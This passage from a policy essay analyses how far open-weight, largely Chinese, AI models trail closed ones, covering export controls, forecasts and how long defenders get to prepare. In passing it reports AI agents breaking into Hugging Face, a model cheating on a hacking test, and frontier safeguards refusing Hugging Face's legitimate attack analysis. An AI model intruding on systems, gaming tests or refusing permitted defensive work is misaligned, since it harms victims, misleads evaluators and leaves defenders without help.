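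The ministry then proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), dated 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that passes any of three thresholds:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
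- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to have used more than about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute threshold. Four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. Developers could design their models to stay just under 2 trillion, but the top-ten criterion is vague enough to cover many of those models too. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, as covering large or leading models only if their developers trained them on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security or public safety.

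The draft is surprisingly lenient toward publication. Xinhua reports that open-sourcing would qualify for an automatic licence, granted more or less on filing, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreign customers could use a covered model over the internet without a licence. But installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. Automatic licences would be available for lower-risk exports, such as when the Chinese developer owns the servers. A developer that needs a foreign cloud company's chips might find it easier to publish the weights than to send that company a private copy.

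The ministry already requires companies to register such exports while it finishes the rule. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. Yicai does not say what the companies released, but two days earlier DeepSeek had published its internal software for running models, which is much less sensitive than a flagship model's weights. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes the government's reassurances to an account linked to the state broadcaster.

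Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it is well above the parameter threshold and Moonshot published it nearly three weeks after registration became compulsory. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so the draft rule alone probably did not keep it closed.

The final rule could be stricter. The comment period ended on 15 November, and five days later the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the scope of both the controls and the registration requirement remained unsettled. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so. That seems right, because officials who grant licences automatically can later decide to examine each case.

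Beijing is already most restrictive about hacking ability. The draft would prohibit exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and would require a licence for using AI to find software flaws. In November, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their recent models. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Chinese developers may therefore keep publishing models that are close to the frontier overall but further behind in hacking. However, removing attack material from the training data is an imperfect safeguard, and a good coding model may still help attackers.

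### Open models from companies with plenty of chips

A strong open model from a company with plenty of chips would shorten open models' lag behind closed ones, whatever happened in China. Meta showed this in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, when open models briefly caught up. On Raschka's Progress Index, the strongest open model from outside China in late 2026 is Amazon's Ergo, which scores 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI score lower still.

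Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so an open model as good as their best would compete with their own products. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, though Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the company planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Mistral has long published its models' weights but has much less compute than the leading companies.

Nvidia has a stronger motive, because it sells chips to whoever runs the model. In March 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab share research, data and compute to build open frontier models, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Amazon is in a similar position, because it rents out the machines that other companies use to run open models. Lambert expects American open models to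 regain users slowly from early 2027 and mentions Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron. But he is forecasting their popularity, and a cheap or convenient model can become popular without being close to the frontier.

### Chips and publication together

Without the Chinese models, the lag in early December 2026 would have been about six months instead of three. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, their existing ones would remain available, so the lag would rise day by day until a better open model appeared, rather than jump straight to six months. A growing chip shortage adds to the lag more slowly, by roughly one to two months per year under the earlier formula. Over a year or two, decisions about publication could therefore change the gap more than the supply of chips does.

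| Chinese compute | Developers publish their best models | Developers keep their best models closed |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | The lag grows slowly, up to that of the best open model from elsewhere | The lag rises to that of the best open model from elsewhere, and China's chips no longer affect it |
| Loose | The lag stays short or shrinks | The lag rises in the same way, even if China catches up with the United States |

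The top-left case describes 2026 and is fairly stable, because developers that cannot serve all their users lose little by publishing their models. The bottom-right case could also be stable, since a developer with plenty of chips can profit from keeping its customers. Relaxing the controls might therefore shorten the lag at first but lengthen it a few years later, if Chinese companies start selling access to the kinds of models they used to release openly. The top-right case would probably require Beijing to tighten its licences or several developers to adopt policies like DeepSeek's, and it is most likely to begin with models that are good at hacking.

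## The forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasters have disagreed about the gap since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Amodei argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the supply of chips would decide whether China had the most powerful AI of 2026 and 2027. *2028*, which his company Anthropic published in May 2026, describes one future in which the United States has a commanding lead within two years and another in which Chinese developers are close to the frontier or past it.

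Other predictions are narrower and easier to check. In June 2026 Elon Musk, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie and the pseudonymous AI blogger Teortaxes argued on X about when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (华尔街见闻, *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？*, 2026). At about the same time, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) half-jokingly named the day open models would catch up with closed ones. Forecasts made since America's November 2026 rule on rented chips are more pessimistic about China. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

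| Forecaster | Made | Gap | Prediction | Expected cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | US–China | Only the US and its allies have the most powerful AI of 2026–2027, unless China gets millions of chips | Chip supply |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | US–China | 3–6 months through 2028 | China pools its chips; US enforcement stays weak |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | US–China | Unlikely to narrow much in 2–3 years, then uncertain | Controls and slow Chinese chip production |
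| Anthropic | May 2026 | US–China | 12–24 months by 2028 if Washington tightens its rules, a near tie if not | Chips and distillation |
| Liang | May 2026 | US–China | A target of 3–6 months, with no date | More chips for DeepSeek |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Mid-2026 | Open–closed | Closed developers clearly draw ahead, with no date | User feedback and money |
| Dborin | About June 2026 | Open–closed | No gap on 3 December 2026 by one trend line, about 5 months by another | Past trends |
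| Teortaxes | June 2026 | China to Fable 5 | November or December 2026 | A past lag of about 7 months |
| Musk | June 2026 | China to Fable 5 | Early 2027 | None given |
| Tang | June 2026 | China to Fable 5 | Sooner than Musk said | None given |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | US–China | Up to 9 months, with no date | Limits on chips and distillation |

No forecaster in the table gave a probability for the size of the gap. Neither Metaculus, a forecasting platform, nor the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, seems to have asked directly how many months Chinese or open models will trail. Most of the forecasts in the table are about the gap between the US and China, so they apply to open models only as long as the best Chinese models remain downloadable.

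### The argument over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Nine days later, someone on X asked Teortaxes when Chinese models would reach its level. Teortaxes rated Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but, allowing for vision, put the overall Chinese lag at about seven months. Teortaxes believed Anthropic had reached the level of Mythos Preview by early February, so expected a Chinese model as good as Fable in November or December. Musk replied that it would probably happen in the first quarter of 2027. Tang wrote that it "won't take that long". Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, took this as a promise for 2026.

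Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Raschka's figures show this indirectly, since no closed model reached Kimi's score of 337 before Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. Customers could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, and anyone could download it from 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. By this measure Tang was right, although the model came from one of his competitors. Teortaxes's forecast was right if the download date counts, and about a week late otherwise. Musk was at least two months too pessimistic about China.

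Musk may still have been right if models are judged by their real usefulness. According to 华尔街见闻, he added that usefulness was harder to catch up on than benchmarks, and that Anthropic's strength in it showed in its revenue instead of its scores. Some evidence at the time supported this. GLM-5.2 was less than a point behind Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, but scored 13 to Opus's 26 on the harder SWE-Marathon.

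Cloutier and colleagues had the same experience with Kimi K3. By August it could score higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. So a Chinese model may have matched Fable 5 within about seven weeks, within five months or not at all, depending on what counts as a match, which makes forecasts without a specified test very hard to score.

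### Extending the trend lines

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the time lag between closed and open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin offered that forecast jokingly, then repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

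On the target date, the best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's closely related index. The flat trend line came closer than the falling one, but it still overestimated the gap by almost two months. Dborin's comparison also explains some of the disagreement among forecasters. People who mainly follow coding see open models catching up fast, while people who average over many skills see almost no change.

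Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first strong closed model of each. In the reasoning era it took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six. They find that the time has halved with each era. If it halved again, open models would match the next breakthrough in about two and a half to three months.

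Two halvings are weak evidence for a forecast. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. When DeepSeek's update caught up with o1-preview, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead of both.

Longer safety testing by closed developers could also make followers look faster than they are, but this probably doesn't explain the trend. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training ended, whereas Anthropic took about 114 days to release Fable, if training of the underlying Mythos model ended in mid-February.

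Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that is more useful than their halving rule. A closed developer jumps ahead with a new method, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. If this is right, a forecast of a wider gap will tend to look accurate just after a jump and inaccurate half a year later, even if the supply of chips has not changed. Scoring such a forecast properly takes several years of measurements.

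### The forecasts of a steady lag

The AI Futures Project has the best record so far. Its forecast range of three to six months includes or nearly includes most of the general measurements made in 2026. The main exceptions are private benchmarks, which showed a longer lag. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* also puts the recent Chinese lag at around six months.

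However, the group's reasoning has not held up as well as its number. The group assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026, but that May Liang complained that too many developers were competing, which suggests that pooling had not begun. The AI Futures Project had written that America's compute lead would be wider without pooling. Under the earlier formula, its estimates of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's compute in 2024 would mean a lag of seven to ten months, so Chinese developers have done better than the group's argument implies.

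If Washington continued to enforce the controls poorly, the group expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expected a strong lead in 2027 that would last until 2035 or longer. The difference comes mostly from when China can make enough of its own chips, which the group put in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States also restricted key equipment and components. These dates look more realistic than Futurum's 2027 or 2028, given how little Huawei produces.

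Epoch AI's forecast of April 2026 is more cautious. Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It also saw several reasons why the gap might grow. It was much less certain about later years, which depend on future export rules, on smuggling and renting, and on how much Beijing wants the most advanced AI.

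This forecast runs until 2028 or 2029, and the early evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's own index showed a slightly larger gap in May, while Raschka's measure of the lag at release fell by a month between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Neither change is large enough to be strong evidence. But the American build-out that Epoch AI expected to widen the compute gap is on course. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

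### The forecasts of a long American lead

Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected both the United States and China to have such systems if China could get that many chips. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while.

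On this view, short lags in the meantime prove little, because cheaper models don't need millions of chips. Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which many Chinese companies could afford. R1 therefore doesn't refute his forecast, and the models of 2026 probably don't either. It is also unclear whether his condition applies to China as a whole, which may already have compute on the scale of millions of chips, or to a single developer such as DeepSeek, which has only a tiny fraction of that. The forecast would clearly fail if a Chinese developer built a system of the kind Amodei described by the end of 2027 without anything like a million chips.

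Anthropic makes the same argument in a May 2026 paper. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the loopholes in the chip rules and stop distillation. The paper cites a study estimating that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a ratio of 11 gives a lag of just under 11 months. A 12-month lag requires a ratio of 15, and a 24-month lag requires a ratio of 225. The lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible because the ratio between two companies can be larger than the ratio between their countries, but chips alone can't produce a 24-month lag.

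Anthropic also expects a lead in chips to turn into a lead in algorithms. That could happen, but the size of the effect is still a guess. The company has a commercial interest in both policies it recommends.

Almost any lag in 2028 could fit one of the paper's two scenarios. The November rule makes the forecast easier to test because it closed part of the rental loophole that Anthropic complained about. Anthropic's forecast will have failed if the US government enforces the rule, distillation becomes much harder, and Chinese models are still only four months behind in 2028.

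In mid-2026, Lambert expected American laboratories' closed models to pull clearly ahead of open ones, though he was surprised that they had not already done so. He based this forecast less on chips than on money and user feedback. He also thought that closed models were more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, and that this would help them most with office workers who bring a new problem every day.

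Since then, K3.1 Pro has come out with benchmark scores closer to those of the best closed models than K3's were, which counts against his forecast. But he set no date, and part of his forecast is about qualities that he says benchmarks don't capture well. His weaker claim, that open models will not keep up in every area, is already true, since Barry's results show that they lag in hacking.

### The warnings since November 2026

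The newest predictions come from the developers. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so in that case the next major release would arrive in July 2027 at the earliest.

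Z.ai is also late. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The restrictions can hardly have caused the whole delay, because they took effect on 19 November, when the model was already due, and they allow operators to continue existing services until February.

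Longer intervals would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a model is ℓ months behind when it comes out, and the next one appears T months later. The lag grows from ℓ to ℓ + T in the meantime, so its average is

ℓ + T/2.

If the lag is two months at release, it averages five months when releases are six months apart and eight months when they are twelve months apart. The actual increase in the average lag would be smaller, because other developers would release models in between and Moonshot could release improved versions of an existing model. It released K3.1 Pro only 100 days after K3.

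Ahmed's forecast of nine months is similar, but it appears to be the writer's own estimate rather than the result of a separate study. It seems to start from a lag of three to six months, which the article attributes to Mozilla, and to assume that the limits on distillation work. Nine months is plausible as the average for a bad year, and *How far behind are open models?* had already found lags of eight to ten months on private benchmarks before the November rule existed.

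Others in the industry are pessimistic but don't estimate the lag. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the combined limits on chips and distillation as a "total lockdown" in the short term. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Chen's online post about the industry's "darkest hour" circulated widely before it was taken down.

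These warnings are more specific than most of the earlier forecasts, but they describe the worst case. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might still lease computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also release the H200s stored in Hong Kong. Smaller developers are less able to wait, because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors.

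### Why the gap has grown so little

The export controls began in October 2022, and four years later Epoch AI estimated that the general lag of open models behind closed ones was still only about four months. There are three main explanations for why any widening has come late or been small, and each implies something different for 2027.

Leaked compute is the best-documented explanation for the short lags. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers appear to have used Blackwell chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. Hindustan Times cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The short lags would continue if the leaks did. If enforcement removed all of the leaked compute and nothing replaced it, the compute ratio would rise by a factor of about 1.8, which would add roughly two and a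 half months to the lag under the earlier formula.

Forecasters may also have underestimated how long a chip shortage takes to affect published models. If so, even perfect enforcement would have had little visible effect by 2026, because developers were still using older stocks of chips. Open models' lag behind closed ones should then start to grow in the second half of 2027 and keep growing in 2028, by perhaps one or two months a year.

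Finally, compute may matter less than the forecasters assumed. Imitation and distillation may reduce the compute followers need so much that a large increase in the ratio has little effect. If so, the lag would remain at around four months in 2027, even if Chinese training runs stopped growing. Z.ai's strong results with what seem to be older Hopper chips support this view.

The table turns these explanations into rough predictions, starting from Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026. The numbers are illustrative.

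| Explanation | Average lag at the end of 2027 | Developers most affected | First signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute leaked | 6–7 months if enforcement works, about 4 if not | Those that rented or smuggled the most | Large new models from mid-2027 |
| Chips take longer to show in models | 5–6 months and still growing | All that lack large stockpiles | Second half of 2027 |
| Compute matters less | About 4 months | None in particular | None |

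These predictions are only one to three months apart, while estimates of today's lag differ by considerably more, so the average lag in 2027 is unlikely to show by itself which is right. Comparing developers may be more informative. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than some of their competitors, who combine Nvidia chips with domestic hardware. If leaked compute was decisive, Moonshot should fall further behind than DeepSeek. If the shortage was slow to arrive, both should fall behind, while Alibaba's large stockpile of Nvidia chips should protect it for a while.

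The campaign against distillation complicates these forecasts because it began to take effect at about the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects it to affect Chinese developers sooner than the chip rules do. Distilled data are most useful for post-training, which the updates between major models depend on, while limits on remote computing mainly hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. Weak updates in early 2027 would therefore suggest that losing American models' outputs was hurting Chinese developers, and a shortage of strong new base models later in the year would suggest a lack of chips.

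The explanation that compute matters less has not yet had a fair test, because the leading Chinese developers never lost the chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. Leaks and delays can explain much of the record instead, and both are reasons to expect a somewhat longer lag by the end of 2027. But a short lag that year would not prove that compute matters little, because the chip shortage will ease if Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether it can.

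## What a longer lag would do for delayed Western releases

A longer lag helps a cautious developer only if defenders can do something with the extra months, which is the argument's fifth premise. Suppose a Western developer finishes a model and holds back its weights for D months, while a rival publishes a comparable open model after L months. The public then goes without open access to such a model for

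the smaller of D and L.

A 12-month delay postpones open availability by four months if L is four months, and by nine if L is nine. Once the rival has published, waiting longer postpones it no further, but the developer still forgoes the benefits of publishing.

A developer planning a three-month delay gets three months whether L is four or nine, so a longer lag matters only to developers willing to wait longer than the present lag. L also has to be measured from the developer's own model, not from the frontier. A company six months behind the best closed model gains nothing from a delay when open models trail the frontier by four months, because people can already download something better. If open models trailed by nine months, the company would have three months to use. Some Western publishers of open weights are already behind the best open models. Thinking Machines, an American company,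 tested its Inkling models and concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that they were unlikely to add material risk to what existing open models already posed.

Nobody knows L in advance. Suppose a rival is equally likely to publish after two months or after eight. A developer that plans to wait five months, the average, gets two months of useful delay in the first case and five in the second, or 3.5 on average. Waiting up to eight months raises that average to five. Planning a long delay and reconsidering when a rival publishes is therefore better than fixing the delay at the expected lag.

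### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and spreading widely. During this time, people can prepare for what they know criminals will soon be able to do with AI. Her argument relies on the access effect, the falling cost of any given level of capability. Once one model can help a novice attack a power grid, cheaper models will later be able to do the same, however far the frontier has moved by then.

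The buffer can start before the first dangerous model exists. Toner thought it had already begun for AI help with known pathogens when OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help. If testers see an ability coming F months before a model has it, the time to prepare is F plus the smaller of D and L. A test that gives two more months of warning therefore adds as much preparation time as two more months of lag would, without requiring export controls.

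Similar ideas appear in other work on preparedness. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, and recommends it partly because controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present stage of open-weight AI as a narrow window in which threats are still fairly limited, and recommends that societies use it to build defences and detection systems. It also warns that preparation must not replace efforts to govern the models themselves.

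Thinking Machines describes how a developer could widen access in stages during the delay. Defenders get access first, through the developer's service. Vetted defenders can then train the model further for their own work, such as detecting attacks, while selected safety researchers examine its internals. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights, so the developer can see how people misuse the model while it can still stop them. The company doesn't treat publishing the weights as an automatic last step, and it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

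Firefox shows how much the first stage can achieve. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the new model and better techniques for directing models and filtering out false alarms. A defender without those techniques would probably need some of the buffer to develop them.

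### A buffer that has already run out

Mythos Preview is a rough test of the premise, because open models have since caught up with it in some respects. In April, the security executive Alex Stamos estimated that defenders had "something like six months" before open models could find bugs as well as it did, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Open models came close slightly sooner than that, with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

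For several weeks little seemed to happen, and Nathan Lambert wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. After a flood of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) reconsidered that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely stood by it but was nervous, and he expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains software.

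The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence because they are reports of vulnerabilities, not attacks, and many may come from defenders using the buffer as intended. Closed models can find bugs too, so the timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. But Lambert also cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyberattack responders were strained, which suggests that much of the repair work remained when the five months ended.

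### Which risks a few months can shrink

Flaws can now be found quickly, but jyn, an engineer who wrote about GLM-5.3 on a personal blog, argues that the hard part is deploying the fixes, since critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid downtime. A Linux fix doesn't protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Epoch AI's October 2026 finding supports this argument, because attackers with an open model can use some published fixes to exploit the flaws before users receive the updates.

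A simple calculation shows where a longer lag would help most. Suppose a fix exists from the start and systems install it after τ months on average, with the same chance each month for every system still unprotected. The share protected when the open model arrives is

1 − e^(−L/τ).

| Average time to install (τ) | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | Nearly 100% |
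| 6 months | 49% | 78% |
| 24 months | 15% | 31% |

The times in the table are illustrative. Five more months would hardly matter for software that updates itself, which is safe under either lag. They would matter most for systems that take about half a year to update, such as business software that a company tests before installing. Hospital equipment and industrial machinery may belong in the last row, where more than two-thirds of systems would still be exposed after nine months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an expert who contrasts a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week, with a hospital, which cannot.

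Biological defences probably vary as much. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers more strictly within months if regulators required it, but new vaccines and the factories to make them take longer. Toner suggests both, along with stockpiles of protective equipment, but stresses that she is not an expert in the field. Advance warning helps least when there is nothing to repair. For example, freely available image models have long allowed people to make sexual images of others without their consent, and victims cannot prevent this with a software patch.

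People also have to act on the warning. Astral Codex Ten argues that societies hate preparing for a threat but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it has done some damage. On this view, governments would waste much of a longer lag and respond after the first serious incident. Responding that late may be tolerable for hacking, where early attacks would probably be damaging but limited. It is riskier for bioterrorism, which is so rare that AI could become very dangerous before any small attack alerted people. The essay calls this the best counterargument to its own relaxed position.

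The extra months also help defenders less if they have no access to the closed models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. A longer lag would have left it with a weaker open model. Developers that delay releasing a model therefore need to quickly give ordinary defenders another way to use it.

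### Measuring the lag that matters

The L in the rule is the time until open models match one dangerous ability, which a general index can overstate or understate. In 2026, open models lagged longer in hacking than on Epoch AI's general index, so a developer relying on the index could have thought defenders had no time left when they still did.

The hacking average could mislead too. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, the best published result in jyn's comparison and just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no lag. On the harder test of exploiting flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, while Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Z.ai and OpenAI dispute the exact numbers, but a difference that large is unlikely to disappear.

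Multistage attacks provide a third estimate of the lag. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. In a separate bug-finding test, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Scores on well-known code may therefore make the lag on unfamiliar code look shorter than it is, although Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

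UK AISI says its hacking results don't support inferences about other capabilities. The lag in biology could be quite different from the lag in hacking, and someone would have to measure it separately. Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biological knowledge depends partly on particular documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Early experiments with this are promising, but a model that reasons well might work out some of what is missing. If Chinese developers filtered their data this way, their models could be close to the frontier in general but far behind it in biology.

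The most useful figure for policy would be how long after the first closed model the first open model crosses a defined danger threshold, measured separately for each ability. Suppose rivals will match a model's hacking ability after four months and its biological knowledge after nine. Publishing the model at four months would give up little protection against hacking but five months of protection against biological misuse. The developer could wait nine months, or publish sooner with the biological knowledge removed, if users couldn't restore it through further training.

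### Objections to relying on a lag

The simplest objection is that a longer lag only postpones access, so everyone can download after nine months what they could otherwise have downloaded after four. Toner accepts this and regards permanent prevention as the wrong goal. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would become intrusive and ineffective in the same way. A temporary delay is worthwhile if it leads to lasting improvements, such as repaired bugs.

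Even so, a delay can be too short to achieve much. Lawfare doubted in May 2026 that keeping Mythos or GPT-5.5 within an approved circle for 90 days would do as much as people hoped. It suggested that the government first find out how many flaws each new model uncovers and whether companies fix them. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, called for urgent action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought such abilities could be limited to well-meaning users. Lambert had been more positive in April, calling a lag of six to 18 months between closed and open models a good balance in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Most measurements in 2026 put the lag at six months or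 less, so by his standard a somewhat longer one would be welcome.

Faster progress raises a harder problem. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind. If ability doubles every d months, the closed leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

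2^(L/d).

That is a factor of two for the 5.7-month lag Lyptus measured and three for a nine-month lag. If the doubling time fell to three months, a 5.7-month lag would mean a factor of 3.7, and defenders would have the same number of months to prepare for a much larger jump.

The reply is that defenders with the newest closed models would also have a larger advantage over attackers with open ones. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. But hospitals will not install updates twice as fast just because models improve twice as fast, and she says she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. The reply also depends on attackers not spending more. Lyptus found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised its task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the measured rate. If open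 models benefit as much, a well-funded attacker could make up for the whole lag by buying more tokens, though defenders could do the same.

The protection could also end early. Someone might steal a closed model's weights, another company with plenty of chips might publish a strong model, or a new technique might turn models that people have already downloaded into much better hackers. In August 2026 Tech Policy Press reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. None of this depends on how many chips China has. If such events occur at a rate of h per month, the expected protection from a delay longer than L is

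(1 − e^(−hL)) / h.

If the chance of a leak is 2% a month, lengthening the lag from four months to nine adds 4.4 months of protection, close to the full five. At 10% a month, it adds only 2.6. The risk of leaks therefore reduces the value of a longer lag, but doesn't remove it unless leaks are very likely. Because of this risk, any plan to delay publication also has to include security at the leading laboratories. Even if stolen weights never become public, the hostile government or criminal group that holds them could be the attacker that the delay was meant to hold back.

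The last objection is that strict controls could help China make better chips of its own. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose revenue pays for better chips, so a longer lag in 2027 might lead to a shorter one in the 2030s. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner dismissed a related warning, that China would supply whatever chips the United States refused to sell to the United Arab Emirates, as disconnected from what China could produce. Huawei's output supports her view for now. Beijing is also limiting purchases of American chips that China could buy, so relaxing the controls would not necessarily reduce its support for Huawei. But these replies apply only to the next few years. If the controls do speed up Chinese production, they will give defenders extra time only once, and defenders will need to use it before the lag shrinks.

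jyn expects a ban on selling new GPUs to extend the window for a while but not to help in the long term, partly because it cannot affect hardware that people already own. That objection applies to running a model that is already public. Toner draws the line in a better place: controls cannot stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of developers able to train a frontier model. They can lengthen the wait for the next dangerous open model but do almost nothing about the last one.

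### Whether Western developers would wait

Western developers often judge the risk of an open release against the models people can already download. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss posed no substantially greater danger than existing models, a standard that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Each strong Chinese release makes the next Western one easier to justify. If Chinese models fell further behind, a Western developer applying the same test would have to hold its best models back for longer.

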